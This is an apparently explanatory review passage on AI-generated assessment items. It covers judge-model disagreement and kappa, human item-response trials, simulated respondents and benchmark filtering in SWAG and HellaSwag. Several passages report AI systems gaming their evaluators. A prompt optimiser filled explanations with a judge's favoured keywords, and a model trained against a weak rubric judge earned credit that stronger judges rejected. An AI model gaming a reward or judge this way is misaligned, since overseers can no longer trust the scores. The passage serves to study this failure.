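Suppose an item reads "Everyone praised the soup, but Maya found it ___", and the answer key accepts only "disgusting", "horrible" and "revolting". A pupil who writes "unpalatable" gets no marks. Pupils with large vocabularies are the most likely to think of correct words missing from the key, so the item penalises some of the pupils it should reward. In Messick's terms this is construct-irrelevant variance, and it would lower the item's discrimination.

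A companion paper, *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), explains why hostile review may not fix omissions. Models reviewed answer keys for items that asked for a word with a given meaning. The researchers had planted two wrong words in some keys and deleted two right ones from others. Two mid-sized Qwen models caught 71% and 86% of the planted words but restored only 10% and 15% of the deleted ones. Omissions are harder to fix because a reviewer has to think of a missing word before testing it, while a planted word is already on the page. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also added, on average, more than five unsupported words to each key that had nothing wrong with it.

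According to the judge's comments, 316 fill-in items across the whole project failed because of omissions and 33 because of wrong inclusions. In the first round of the small audit, by contrast, wrong inclusions were four times as common as omissions. This is another reason not to rely much on the audit, although the larger count depends on the judge's own diagnoses.

### Three other judges

Chen and colleagues had three other models judge 390 of the items. The sample contained 100 random items from each format, plus 30 items per format that the deployed judge had failed. The new judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.1 and the open model Qwen3-235B, none from the company whose model wrote the items. The researchers withheld the original verdicts and gave the new judges different, much simpler criteria, telling them to reject an item only if a defect was serious enough to prevent its use.

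The table gives the percentage of the randomly chosen items that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Multiple choice | Multiple select | Fill-in | Fill-in minus multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed judge | 98.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 96.0 | 67.3 | −28.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 87.0 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | −1.0 |

If these rates held for the whole run, about 84% of the same items would pass with Gemini as the judge, 92% with GPT-5.1 and almost 100% with Qwen. A developer therefore can't treat 97.8% as the share of items that are fit to use.

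Fill-in items did worst under every judge, though under Qwen the difference was a single item. Gemini and GPT-5.1 both found a much larger problem than the deployed judge had. They agreed on rejecting 9.9% of the fill-in items that the deployed judge had passed, compared with 1.0% of multiple-choice items and no multiple-select items. The usual reason was an incomplete answer key, which accounted for 12 of GPT-5.1's 13 rejections of these fill-in items and 18 of Gemini's 31.

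The new criteria may have led Gemini to give that reason, because they listed an incomplete key as a possible defect. Some rejections may also be too harsh, for example if Gemini rejects a key for lacking a word that no pupil would write. Without human reviewers, we can't assume that a stricter judge is more accurate.

### How much the judges agreed

Each new judge agreed with the deployed judge on 77% to 79% of the 390 items. Raw agreement is hard to interpret when most items pass, because two judges that pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if they fail different ones.

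Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two judges each pass 97% of items and give the same verdict on 95%. If each gave out passes and fails at random in those proportions, they would both pass .97 × .97 of the items and both fail .03 × .03, so they would agree on 94.2% by chance. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

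In this example it is (.950 − .942) / (1 − .942), or about .14. Perfect agreement would give 1, and agreement no better than chance would give 0. Each judge rejects 30 out of 1,000 items, but only 5 items are rejected by both. A developer who replaced one judge with the other would throw out a largely different set of items.

On the 390 items, the deployed judge's kappa was .43 with Gemini, .33 with GPT-5.1 and .12 with Qwen. But that sample contained far more failures than the main run, because the researchers had deliberately added 90. When they reweighted the results to match the main run's failure rates, kappa was between .13 and .14 with all three judges.

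Gemini and Qwen behaved very differently despite those nearly identical figures. Gemini rejected 56% of the items that the deployed judge had failed, but also many that it had passed. Qwen rejected only 8% of the failed items and almost none of the passed ones.

Kappa is also unstable when one verdict is rare. In the example above, agreement of 96% would raise kappa to .31, and agreement of 94% would lower it to just below zero. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of how well models extract legal reasoning, calls this the "kappa paradox". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out for this reason and reports raw agreement alongside two other coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which would be .90 and .95 for the two judges in the example.

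These figures all describe the same verdicts, and which one to use depends on what the developer wants to know. The higher figures reasonably summarize how often the judges agree on an item. If the judge is meant to find the few bad items, kappa is more informative, and the number of shared rejections is clearer still. However, the instability means that .13 is only a rough estimate.

The new judges agreed with one another no better than with the deployed judge, so the deployed judge alone does not explain the weak agreement. On the same 390 items, kappa was .40 between Gemini and GPT-5.1, and .12 and .10 between Qwen and the other two. None of the new judges can therefore serve as the ground truth for evaluating the others.

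### Fails that don't repeat

The deployed judge was also inconsistent. CLAIM's developers sometimes reran it on the same items, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* reports that between 96% and 99% of passes stayed passes, depending on the format. Only 25% of fails stayed fails for fill-in items, and about 41% did for the other formats.

A fail still carried some information, because fill-in items that had failed once failed a second check 25% of the time, against 4.4% for items that had passed. But most of the rejected items would probably have passed if judged again. The writing model was therefore learning to avoid faults that the judge often did not find a second time.

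Because failed items may pass when judged again, it is also easy to raise the pass rate without improving any items. In the main run, 3.5% of the fill-in items failed. If the developers had resubmitted those items unchanged and three quarters had passed, the pass rate would have risen from 96.5% to 99.1%, the same as for multiple choice. Learning Commons' *Vet content quality in production* describes a similar loop for companies that make educational software. The loop scores each text, has a model rewrite any that fall below a threshold, and scores them again, with "No human review step required for routine quality control". Its evaluators may be more consistent than CLAIM's judge, but a company using this loop should check how many failing texts pass the second time without being rewritten.

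The judge's instability may also explain a result that Chen and colleagues interpret differently. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on about 40,000 of the judge's verdicts to imitate it, then compared the two models on 3,593 verdicts from other batches, 6.7% of which were fails.

| Training method | Same verdict as the judge | Judge's fails that the imitator caught | Imitator's fails that the judge shared |
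|---|---|---|---|
| None (pass everything) | 93.3% | 0% | – |
| Verdicts only | 93.4% | 8.3% | 55.6% |
| Failing items repeated four times | 91.0% | 22.1% | 28.0% |
| Judge's full reasoning added | 73.9% | 63.1% | 15.2% |

The first imitator always produced a properly formatted verdict with scores for each area, but it passed almost every item. Later versions caught more of the items the judge had failed, but they also wrongly failed many others. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can learn the form of a judge's verdicts much more easily than it can learn to make the same decisions.

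The result gives that conclusion some support, but the judge's decisions may have been partly unlearnable. On fill-in items, a second run of the judge would fail only about 25% of the items it had failed before. The second imitator caught 22% of the judge's fails across all formats. The comparison is rough because the items the developers judged twice weren't a random sample. Still, the imitator may have been closer to the judge's real standard than the table suggests. Training it on the average of several verdicts per item would help separate the two explanations.

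### Labels that counted mentions

CLAIM's developers found another problem with its rules. Each rule is labelled with a type of error, such as spelling, factual error or poor distractors (the wrong options in a multiple-choice item). A program assigned these labels by searching the judge's comments for keywords. To check the labels, the developers had GPT-5.1 label 450 failing items from the same comments and compared the results.

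Keyword matching flagged faulty distractors in 90.7% of the failing multiple-choice items, compared with 22.0% by GPT-5.1's labels. The judge's comments on multiple-choice items nearly always discuss the distractors, even when the fault is elsewhere, and keyword matching counted every mention as a fault. For fill-in items, the keyword figure was too low, at 10.0% compared with 29.3% by GPT-5.1's labels. Across all the labels, kappa between the two methods was .27.

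The labels affected which rules went into the writing model's prompt. When CLAIM chose ten rules for a prompt, it first took one from each category to cover a range of problems. If the labels are wrong, the ten rules may be much less varied than they appear. For example, the rule about the letter B corrects a factual error but is filed under "difficulty mismatch".

The labels had also influenced the design. Early in the project, the developers noticed that few rejected items had faulty logic and that many seemed to contain small errors about vowel sounds, syllables and dictionary use. They built the store of rules partly to supply knowledge of these topics. But keyword matching labeled 17% to 22% of the failing items in each format as having a phonetics error, while GPT-5.1 found one in at most 2%. Chen and colleagues have since withdrawn the conclusion that these topics need special treatment.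 The rules may still have been useful, because a correction can be right even if its label is wrong.

### Whether optimisation caused the gap

The three other judges evaluated only finished items, so their disagreement with the deployed judge has at least two possible explanations. The deployed judge may have been lenient about answer keys from the start, or the loop may have led the writing model to produce items that this particular judge tended to accept. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may come from the judge's quirks.

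The pattern across formats fits both explanations. The judges disagreed most about fill-in items, which had gone through several rounds of new instructions, and much less about multiple-choice items, which had needed none. But fill-in items are also the ones with open-ended answer keys, so judges would probably disagree about them even without any optimisation.

A loop can learn to produce whatever its judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a loop that optimised prompts for a different task, in which a judge model scored written explanations. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of them. This raised the score but added nothing of substance. CLAIM's judge also reads an explanation with every item, so the writing model could have learned similar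 habits from the accepted examples.

Researchers have to measure a disagreement over time to find out whether optimisation causes it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) with a model they trained to answer medical and science questions. One judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria and supplied the score for training. Three stronger judges from different companies checked the same answers but had no influence on the training.

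A weak training judge's score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the training judge had newly counted as met. Between the start and end of training, the share of these that all three panel judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% in the medical questions and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend.

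The starting figures matter as much as the rise, because a researcher who saw only the final 65% in the medical run might blame all of it on optimisation, although more than half was there at the first measurement. CLAIM's check has no starting figure, so it has the same limitation. The three judges could supply one by scoring fill-in items that the same model wrote in the earliest round. If the gap between their scores and the deployed judge's was already 10 to 30 points, optimisation probably wasn't the main cause.

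Mahmoud and colleagues also found that a better judge doesn't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, judges who used the criteria preferred its answers, while judges who compared overall quality preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. CLAIM's check changed both the judge and the criteria, so it can't show which caused the disagreement.

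### What to do when judges disagree

Disagreement between judges is a useful warning even when its cause is unknown. *Judging the Judges* (2026), in which human experts reviewed several models' evaluations of school science materials, recommends treating disagreement as information about the models' different priorities. In CLAIM's main run, Gemini and GPT-5.1 would together reject around 360 of the fill-in items that the deployed judge passed. A human editor with limited time could review those before the other 3,300 or so.

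Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because judges can share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on pairs of answers for which they already knew the better one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of .56. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the equivalent number of independent judges is

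n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For these three the result is 1.4, so a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than three separate opinions. Adding weaker open models increased the amount of independent evidence because they made different errors. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found a similar problem with two small judges, whose scores correlated .53 with each other but only .28 and .34 with human ratings.

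Some judge models' ratings agree with those of human experts. *ChemExplain* (2026), which presents a set of questions about chemical reasoning, used a judge model to screen 1,264 candidate questions. Eight chemists then rated 600 of the accepted questions on the same four criteria, and their ratings also put every question at or above the judge's pass mark. They also rated 60 rejected questions without knowing the judge's decisions. Those questions averaged 3.68 from both the chemists and the judge, below the pass mark of 4.

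Including the rejected questions mattered because experts who see only accepted items can't tell whether the judge is rejecting good ones. CLAIM's developers have prepared a similar study, in which two people would rate 360 items without seeing the judge's verdicts, but have not yet reported results.

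## What human test-takers show about generated items

Reviewers can spot a wrong answer key or a confusing sentence, but they can only guess how hard an item is or whether stronger pupils will do better on it. CPIG used no human test-takers, and CLAIM's 97.8% pass rate came from a judge model. Other researchers have given generated items to college students, schoolchildren and volunteers. Many of the items worked well, but automated scores, and sometimes expert ratings, poorly predicted which ones would.

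### What people's answers add

The two-parameter logistic model is a standard way to describe how an item behaves. It gives the chance that a particular person answers correctly:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Harder items have a higher b and a lower share of correct answers. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises as ability increases around b.

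On an item with a = 1.3 and b = −0.45, a student one standard deviation below average has a 33% chance of answering correctly, an average student 64%, and a student one standard deviation above average 87%. If a were only 0.5, the weaker student would have a 43% chance and the stronger one 67%, so the item would distinguish between them much less well. If a is negative, stronger students do worse on the item than weaker ones.

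Human answers can also reveal differential item functioning, where people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. If this item's difficulty, b, were −0.45 for boys and 0.20 for girls, a boy of average ability would have a 64% chance of answering correctly and a girl of the same ability 44%.

Estimating an item's difficulty and discrimination takes many responses. *Difficulty as a Proxy for Measuring Intrinsic Cognitive Load Item* (2025) used the simpler Rasch model, which gives every item the same discrimination, and still left out items with fewer than 100 responses. Estimating discrimination as well takes more. If an item's true correlation with the total score is .30, 95% of samples of 45 people will show a correlation between .01 and .55. With 300 people, the range is .19 to .40.

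### Exams for 91 college classes

One of the largest trials, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025), tested the output of a generate-score-revise loop. OpenAI's o3-mini, now an old model, read each class's course materials and wrote multiple-choice questions one at a time. The same model then judged each question "good" or "bad", and up to five of each went into the next prompt as examples, so the loop revised the prompt rather than the individual questions. Once it had 20 good questions, another round of judging removed any that didn't suit the course or had a disputed answer key, and kept the ten that the judge considered hardest.

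A total of 1,208 students in 71 classes took these exams. Another 478 students in 20 statistics classes took questions from a practice paper for Advanced Placement (AP) Statistics, a standardised American exam. All of them had taken the same quantitative reasoning test at the start of term, which put the two groups on a common scale.

| | Generated questions | AP questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 39% |
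| Average difficulty, b | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination, a | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Highest reliability of a ten-question exam, on average | .79 | .72 |

The generated questions were clearly easier, even though the judge had picked the hardest ones. The difference in discrimination could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 0.25.

The reliability in the last row depends on the student's ability. An item provides information equal to a²P(1 − P), and ten items with total information I have a reliability of I / (1 + I). For ten copies of the worked item, reliability is .81 for a student whose ability equals b, but only .39 for one two standard deviations above average. (This assumes that the answers are independent given ability, which would not be true of real copies.) The generated exams were most reliable for students slightly below average, and the AP questions were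 most reliable for students slightly above average.

These are good results for questions that cost almost nothing to write. But the comparison is less direct than it looks in the table, because Isley and colleagues did not assign exams at random and the generated questions covered many subjects besides statistics. About 17 students per class took each generated exam, while about 200 answered each AP question. The statistical model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average for all questions, so it would tend to make the generated questions look more alike than they were. This may partly explain why none of them had low discrimination, compared with 8% of the AP questions.

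It is also unclear what the generated questions discriminated on. The model uses a single ability for each student across both the quantitative test in January and the course exam months later. A question about programming languages could therefore get a high discrimination value (*a*) because students who are good at numbers tend to answer it correctly, regardless of what they learned on the course.

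The trial shows that questions from a loop can work with real students, but it included no exams made without the loop, so it doesn't show whether the judging and prompt revision improved the questions.

### Forty-five students in one room

A small trial can make generated questions look better or worse than they are. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) gave 45 students 22 questions that GPT-4o had written for a course on language processing. Nobody revised the questions, and experts rated them 4.5 out of 5 on average.

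Wróblewska and colleagues fitted a two-parameter model to 17 generated questions, leaving out five that everyone answered the same way. They report an average discrimination of 0.75 and conclude that generated questions can match human-written ones. However, the values in their table average −0.13, and ten of the 17 are negative. The study also had no human-written test for comparison.

One question has a = −0.42 and b = 9.26. Because a is negative, the formula gives an average student a 98% chance of answering it correctly, though the paper interprets these values as meaning that almost no one did. By the same calculation, an average student has a better than 90% chance on ten of the 17 questions. If 44 of 45 students answer a question correctly, its estimated discrimination depends entirely on which student got it wrong.

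The researchers fitted one scale to both the exam answers and the students' star ratings of the same questions, so "ability" in this model may largely reflect how generously students gave stars. The negative values therefore may not mean that stronger students did worse. The safest conclusion is that the test was too easy. The paper mentions a guideline of about 500 people for stable estimates, though it argues that 50 to 100 can be enough under some conditions.

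### Generated items beside TIMSS items

A much more informative trial mixed generated items with established ones in the same test. In *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation*, Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues (2025) tested 1,201 Polish fourth-graders in autumn 2024. Half of the 192 items came from GPT-4o and half from TIMSS, an international study of achievement in mathematics and science. Each pupil answered about a quarter of the items, so about 300 pupils answered each item.

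The researchers removed duplicates and plainly incorrect items but made no other edits. They then counted statistical problems, such as a difficulty more than two standard deviations from the average or a discrimination below 0.5. An item could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Generated maths (48 items) | TIMSS maths (47) | Generated science (48) | TIMSS science (48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
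| Too easy or too hard | 14 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| Low or negative discrimination | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| A wrong option that hardly anyone chose | 7 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
| At least one problem of any kind | 23 | 18 | 32 | 19 |

Difficulty was the biggest problem. Maths items were often too easy and science items too hard, and no pupil got any credit on one science item. Adding an instruction to make items more challenging produced some harder items but also some very easy ones. Four generated items had negative discrimination, while no TIMSS item did.

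Still, half of the generated maths items had no problems. Ability on the generated items correlated .88 with ability on the TIMSS items in maths and .90 in science, so the two sets measured nearly the same thing. TIMSS items are a demanding standard because specialists have edited and field-tested them for years, while the generated items were first drafts.

The trial also tested whether experts can pick good items without pupils' answers. A third of the generated items came from those an expert panel had rated highly. Of these 32 items, 18 had at least one problem, compared with 18 and 19 of 32 in the two groups that experts had not selected. In science, the experts' choices did better (8 of 16 had problems, against 12 of 16 in each of the other groups), mainly because the experts avoided items that were too hard. In maths, the experts' choices did worse, and they included two of the three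 maths items with negative discrimination. These differences are uncertain with 16 items per group, but high expert ratings clearly didn't guarantee good statistics.

Pupils' answers also revealed items that were near-copies of each other. If two items measure only the general ability, answers to one shouldn't help predict answers to the other once ability is known. Two pairs of maths items failed this test, and in both pairs pupils had to find the area of a rectangle. One pair used the same side lengths, 8 cm and 5 cm. All the items that failed, in maths and science, were generated.

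Two items in each set showed differential functioning between boys and girls. Three of the four were about electrical conductivity and favoured boys. A reviewer could easily approve such an item, because its wording doesn't mention boys or girls.

### Personality items

For *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025) of the American Institutes for Research gave 686 people more than 250 statements about learning agility, proactivity and self-regulation. ChatGPT-4 had written about half of the statements, and the rest came from published questionnaires. The researchers flagged a much larger share of the generated statements for demographic differences, including differences between native and non-native English speakers. Only about 46 people were non-native speakers, so the language comparison is imprecise.

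Four specialists judged that about 20% of the generated items were unrelated to the intended trait. Many items were nearly identical, and the model often made negative items simply by adding "not". *Using Generative AI for Item Development* (Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow) reports that the team had already revised its prompt after reading a first batch and had given the model advice on good item writing.

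The final scales were almost as reliable as the human-written ones, with reliabilities of .83, .87 and .92 against .88, .92 and .89. In every pair, the longer scale was more reliable (9 items against 7, 12 against 9, and 15 against 13). If these figures are Cronbach's alpha and every scale had ten items, the gaps would shrink to about .02. Belwalkar and colleagues describe only one sample, so they may have chosen the items and calculated the reliabilities on the same people, though with 686 people this would have made little difference.

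Reliability doesn't show what a scale measures, but a trial can test this by including an established questionnaire. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models*, had GPT-4 write 40 short scenarios in which people choose what they would do. They gave the unedited items to 443 people along with a standard personality questionnaire. Scores on the two tests correlated .68 for self-consciousness and .67 for gregariousness, but .36 for compliance. The new compliance score correlated slightly more with gregariousness (.39) than with compliance on the questionnaire. These correlations are a reason not to use that scale to measure compliance, even if its wording looks suitable.

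### Simulated respondents miss the people who can't

Simulated respondents could make such trials much cheaper if they answered as people do. Song and Hong (2026) tested this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, using 14 questions about digital skills from a Korean national survey. People rated from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("very much") whether they could do things such as send a file or scan for malware without help. Song and Hong estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 6,245 adults, using a version of the Rasch model for ratings. They then had the open model gpt-oss-120b answer as 1,300 imaginary people who matched the population in age, education, region and sex.

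| | Computer items, people | Computer items, model | Mobile items, people | Mobile items, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha | .97 | .94 | .94 | .94 |
| Average skill (logits) | 0.31 | 2.72 | 1.21 | 2.07 |
| Standard deviation of skill | 3.97 | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Answers of "not at all" | 21.5% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| "Not at all" on every item | 14.2% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% |

Average skill was too high in the model's answers. A gap of 2.4 logits, the unit of the Rasch scale, would raise the chance of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings from 50% to 92%. The spread of skill was also too narrow, mainly because people with very low skill were missing. Among people over 60 with at most primary education, 86% answered "not at all" to every computer item, but none of their simulated counterparts did.

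The ordering of items was partly right. Scanning for malware was the hardest item for both people and the model, but the gap between it and the other items was 1.8 logits larger for the model. A developer who only compared rankings would miss this error.

Alpha failed to reveal any of these problems, and its formula shows why. For k items,

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of total score)

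On the computer items, the sum of the model's item variances was 45% of the human figure, and the variance of its total scores was 41%. Alpha depends on the ratio of these two quantities, which was nearly the same for the model and for humans, so alpha was nearly the same too.

Using the simulated data would have led to bad decisions. "Not at all" was so rare in the simulated answers that a developer would have merged it with the next rating, leaving about a quarter of real people with the lowest possible score on the computer items. The high simulated average would also have suggested adding harder items, but the human answers showed that easier ones were needed too.

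Song and Hong then tried to bring back the missing people by telling the model more about each person's devices and internet use. Among simulated people who hadn't used the internet in the past month, 17% of answers to the computer items were "not at all", compared with 78% among real people who also reported not using it. The model tended to choose "not really" instead. Song and Hong tested only one model with one set of questions, but they cite an audit of 37 models on three questionnaires that also found answers that were too consistent and varied too little.

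For tests with right answers, researchers often use several models as the test-takers, so that their ability varies. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a study that did this for a database course. Difficulty estimated from the models' answers correlated .35 with difficulty for real students. For a medical licensing exam, a different measure based on models' answers had a correlation of about .29. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) instead has models play students of varying ability and fits an item response model to their answers. The resulting estimates of difficulty and discrimination can only be as realistic as the simulated students.

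A correlation of .35 is useful for sorting a large pool of items but too weak for judging a single item. If a developer keeps the tenth of the items predicted to be hardest, their predicted difficulty will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the pool's mean, but their difficulty for real students will average only about 0.6 above it. The American Institutes for Research plans its own study of when generated answers can replace human ones in early validation work.

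### Predicting which items experts will reject

Software could learn from a testing programme's past decisions instead of simulating test-takers. In the study of 52,759 American state test items, Maeda and Lu had Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, write two sentences of criticism or praise about each item. They then trained a classifier on both the item's text and the critique.

The classifier predicted 75% of decisions correctly, a modest improvement over the 66% it would get by accepting every item. By a fairer measure, it rated a rejected item as riskier than an accepted one 80% of the time with the critiques and 76% without them. When the researchers simply asked the small model to accept or reject each item, it did no better than guessing. Most of the classifier's ability to predict decisions came from training on past ones.

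About 86% of the items had gone through field tests with pupils, so the decisions to accept or reject items partly reflect pupils' answers. But developers also rejected items for bias or for mistakes in content or scoring, and only 19% of the rejected items in the test data had a usable explanation. The classifier's input left out the answer keys and pictures, so it couldn't detect a wrong key.

It caught 66% of the items that developers had rejected for statistical reasons, but only 27% of those rejected over bias, sensitivity or accessibility. Its predictions were almost unrelated to how well items discriminated among pupils (a correlation of −.07). It was better at recognising hard items, with a correlation of −.30 between predicted rejection and the share of correct answers. A loop that used these predictions as its metric would therefore tend to produce easier items without improving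 how well they discriminate.

The classifier could still save a lot of work as a first filter. Suppose reviewers or field tests would eventually reject 340 items from a pool of 1,000. At the strictest setting that Maeda and Lu recommend for generated items, the classifier would pass 311 items, including only 34 bad ones. It would also discard 383 good items, which matters little if replacements are easy to generate. The study used ordinary items that nobody had revised to score well on this classifier, so its accuracy might drop over several rounds of such revision.

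### What a human sample costs

With about 300 answers per item, a developer can learn how hard each item is, whether stronger pupils do better on it and whether it duplicates another item. The developer can also detect large differences between groups. The answers alone can't show whether the items together measure reading comprehension or general knowledge, so Li's team added a second questionnaire.

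Recruiting adults online is fairly cheap. Li and colleagues paid each participant about $1.40, or roughly $620 for 443 people, while generating 100 items cost at most a dollar. Testing schoolchildren takes far more work. Muszyński's team ran 90 sessions in 36 schools and discarded the answers of 196 pupils for reasons such as rushing, leaving the test window or starting late.

Collecting human answers in every round of refinement would require a very large number of test-takers. In the Polish trial, each pupil answered about 48 items. At that rate, testing 1,000 candidate items on 300 pupils each would take more than 6,000 pupils per round, and five rounds would take over 31,000. This makes it tempting to reuse the data.

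### When human data become part of the loop

Suppose a developer tests 100 items on people and puts the ten with the highest discrimination into the next prompt. The human answers now influence which items are generated next, so they are no longer a held-out check. The discrimination estimates for those ten items are also too high, because some ranked highly by chance.

That error is much smaller when the sample is larger, and the selected items are also better. Suppose the items' true correlations with ability average .30, with a standard deviation of .10. With 45 pupils, the ten items with the highest observed correlations will have an observed average of about .59 but a true average of about .40. With 300 pupils, the observed average will be about .50 and the true average about .45.

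Cross-validation or a new group of pupils can correct for luck in which items scored well. New pupils are also necessary because classmates share experiences that can affect the results. If the first class had just finished a project on volcanoes, passages about volcanoes may have discriminated unusually well, and a model that imitates the highest-scoring items will write more of them. Those new items would also look good if tested on the same class.

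Testing items on new pupils doesn't solve every problem, because the statistic used to select the items may itself be the wrong target. Selecting for discrimination, like selecting for alpha, can remove a reading test's questions on irony, and the remaining items will still discriminate well in every new group of pupils. Even though the statistic is calculated from real human answers, optimizing for it makes it another proxy for what the test is meant to measure.

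The developer therefore needs both new pupils and a measure that the loop has never used, such as teachers' ratings of how well pupils understand what they read. Checking the finished test takes far fewer pupils than testing every candidate item. A 40-item test needs only 300, because each pupil can answer all of it. If the developer uses a disappointing result to revise the items, the next version will need 300 new pupils.

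## Language-model benchmarks built by searching for difficult or realistic items

When the test-takers are language models instead of pupils, a developer can run every draft item on all of them in an afternoon. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that searches for hard questions this way for about $15 a run. Because the benchmark will rank the same models that answer the draft items, the developer can measure difficulty directly instead of simulating respondents, but the measurement doesn't show why an item is hard.

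A good reason to search for new questions is that fixed benchmarks become less useful over time. According to Anthropic, this happens because test questions end up in the training data of new models, and because models become so capable that the test no longer measures anything interesting. Suppose two models score 98% and 99% on 1,000 questions. They can differ on at most 30 of those questions, so the other 970 can't be used to tell which model is better. If a search finds 1,000 new questions on which the same models score 40% and 55%, the difference is clear. The new questions need correct answer keys, though. If 10 of the original 1,000 keys were wrong, the model that scored 99% might have answered every question correctly.

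### Wrong answers that fool a classifier

An early search of this kind produced *SWAG* (2018), a test of common sense. Each item describes a moment in a video and offers four endings, of which only the real one is correct. When people write the wrong endings, they fall into habits of style that a model can learn to spot. SWAG's developers therefore had a language model write them, and removed the obvious ones by a method called adversarial filtering:

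1. A language model writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. A program splits the items at random into a training part and a test part.
3. The program trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, it replaces the generated endings that the classifier spots easily with others from the pool.
5. It makes a new split, trains a new classifier and repeats until the classifier's accuracy stops falling.
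6. People remove any generated endings that sound realistic.

SWAG's filter combined four simple classifiers, which used features such as length and common words. Their accuracy fell from 60% to nearly chance during filtering. Google's BERT soon scored over 86% on the finished test, close to the human score of 88%.

*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT had done so well on SWAG. BERT still scored 74.8% when it was trained and tested on the endings alone, and 60.4% when the words within each ending were also shuffled, compared with 25% for guessing. It had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. Using BERT as the filter's classifier didn't solve the problem, because the endings written by SWAG's older language model were so distinctive that BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%.

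HellaSwag, the replacement, used a better text generator (the first GPT) and BERT as the classifier, and added how-to articles to the video captions. This time the filter worked, but it could not distinguish subtly wrong endings from good ones, since both fool a classifier. On the video items, people at first chose the intended ending only 60% of the time. Crowd workers then replaced generated endings that seemed realistic over several rounds, and human accuracy rose to 94%. BERT's accuracy rose too, which suggests that some of the difficulty had come from faulty items.

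The finished benchmark had 70,000 items. People scored 95.6% and the largest BERT 47.3%. Every other model Zellers and colleagues tested scored lower, so the items were also hard for models that weren't used in the filter. They expected later models to need new tests, and argued that benchmarks should evolve along with the models.

### HellaSwag without the questions

Instead, HellaSwag became a standard test that thousands of people used to compare models. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 items in the public validation set. It flagged the following faults.

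| Fault | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Ungrammatical question | 39.7% |
| At least one nonsensical wrong option | 84.5% |
| Nonsensical correct option | 1.5% |
| Several equally good options | 21.1% |
| No plausible option | 4.1% |
| Wrong answer key | 3.7% |

These rates depend on one model's judgement, so they are only estimates.

Chizhov and colleagues also ran ten models with the question removed, leaving little more than the four options. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. All ten models answered 18% of the items correctly without seeing the question. The researchers conclude that HellaSwag doesn't accurately measure common-sense reasoning.

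The 68% figure somewhat overstates the problem. A model that can pick the right ending from the options alone will normally keep its answer when it reads the question, even if it understands the question perfectly. Comparing the scores is more useful. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 84% with the question and 62% without it, so the question clearly helped. Spotting an absurd ending without the question may also take a little common sense.

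Even so, Qwen earned about 60 of its 84 points on items that it also answered correctly without seeing the question. One model could therefore outscore another by being better at noticing clumsy writing, which the test is not meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). Length also gave some answers away. A small Llama model answered 72% of items correctly when the right ending was the longest, but 59% when a wrong ending was the longest. The filter could remove only the clues that BERT could use in 2019, and later models evidently use others.

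Chizhov and colleagues released a cleaned subset called GoldenSwag, with 1,525 items. Among other things, they removed every remaining item that at least seven of their ten models could answer without the question. On the subset, the smaller models did worse than chance when they saw only the options. Part of this drop was inevitable because the same models had helped select the items. Models that were not used in the selection would give a fairer test.

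Benchmarks other than HellaSwag also have flaws. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found recurring weaknesses in definitions, tasks and scoring that undermine the conclusions people draw from the results. Chizhov and colleagues also cite an audit that found serious errors in at least 5% of the items in GSM8K, a popular set of mathematical word problems.

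### Searching for hard topics

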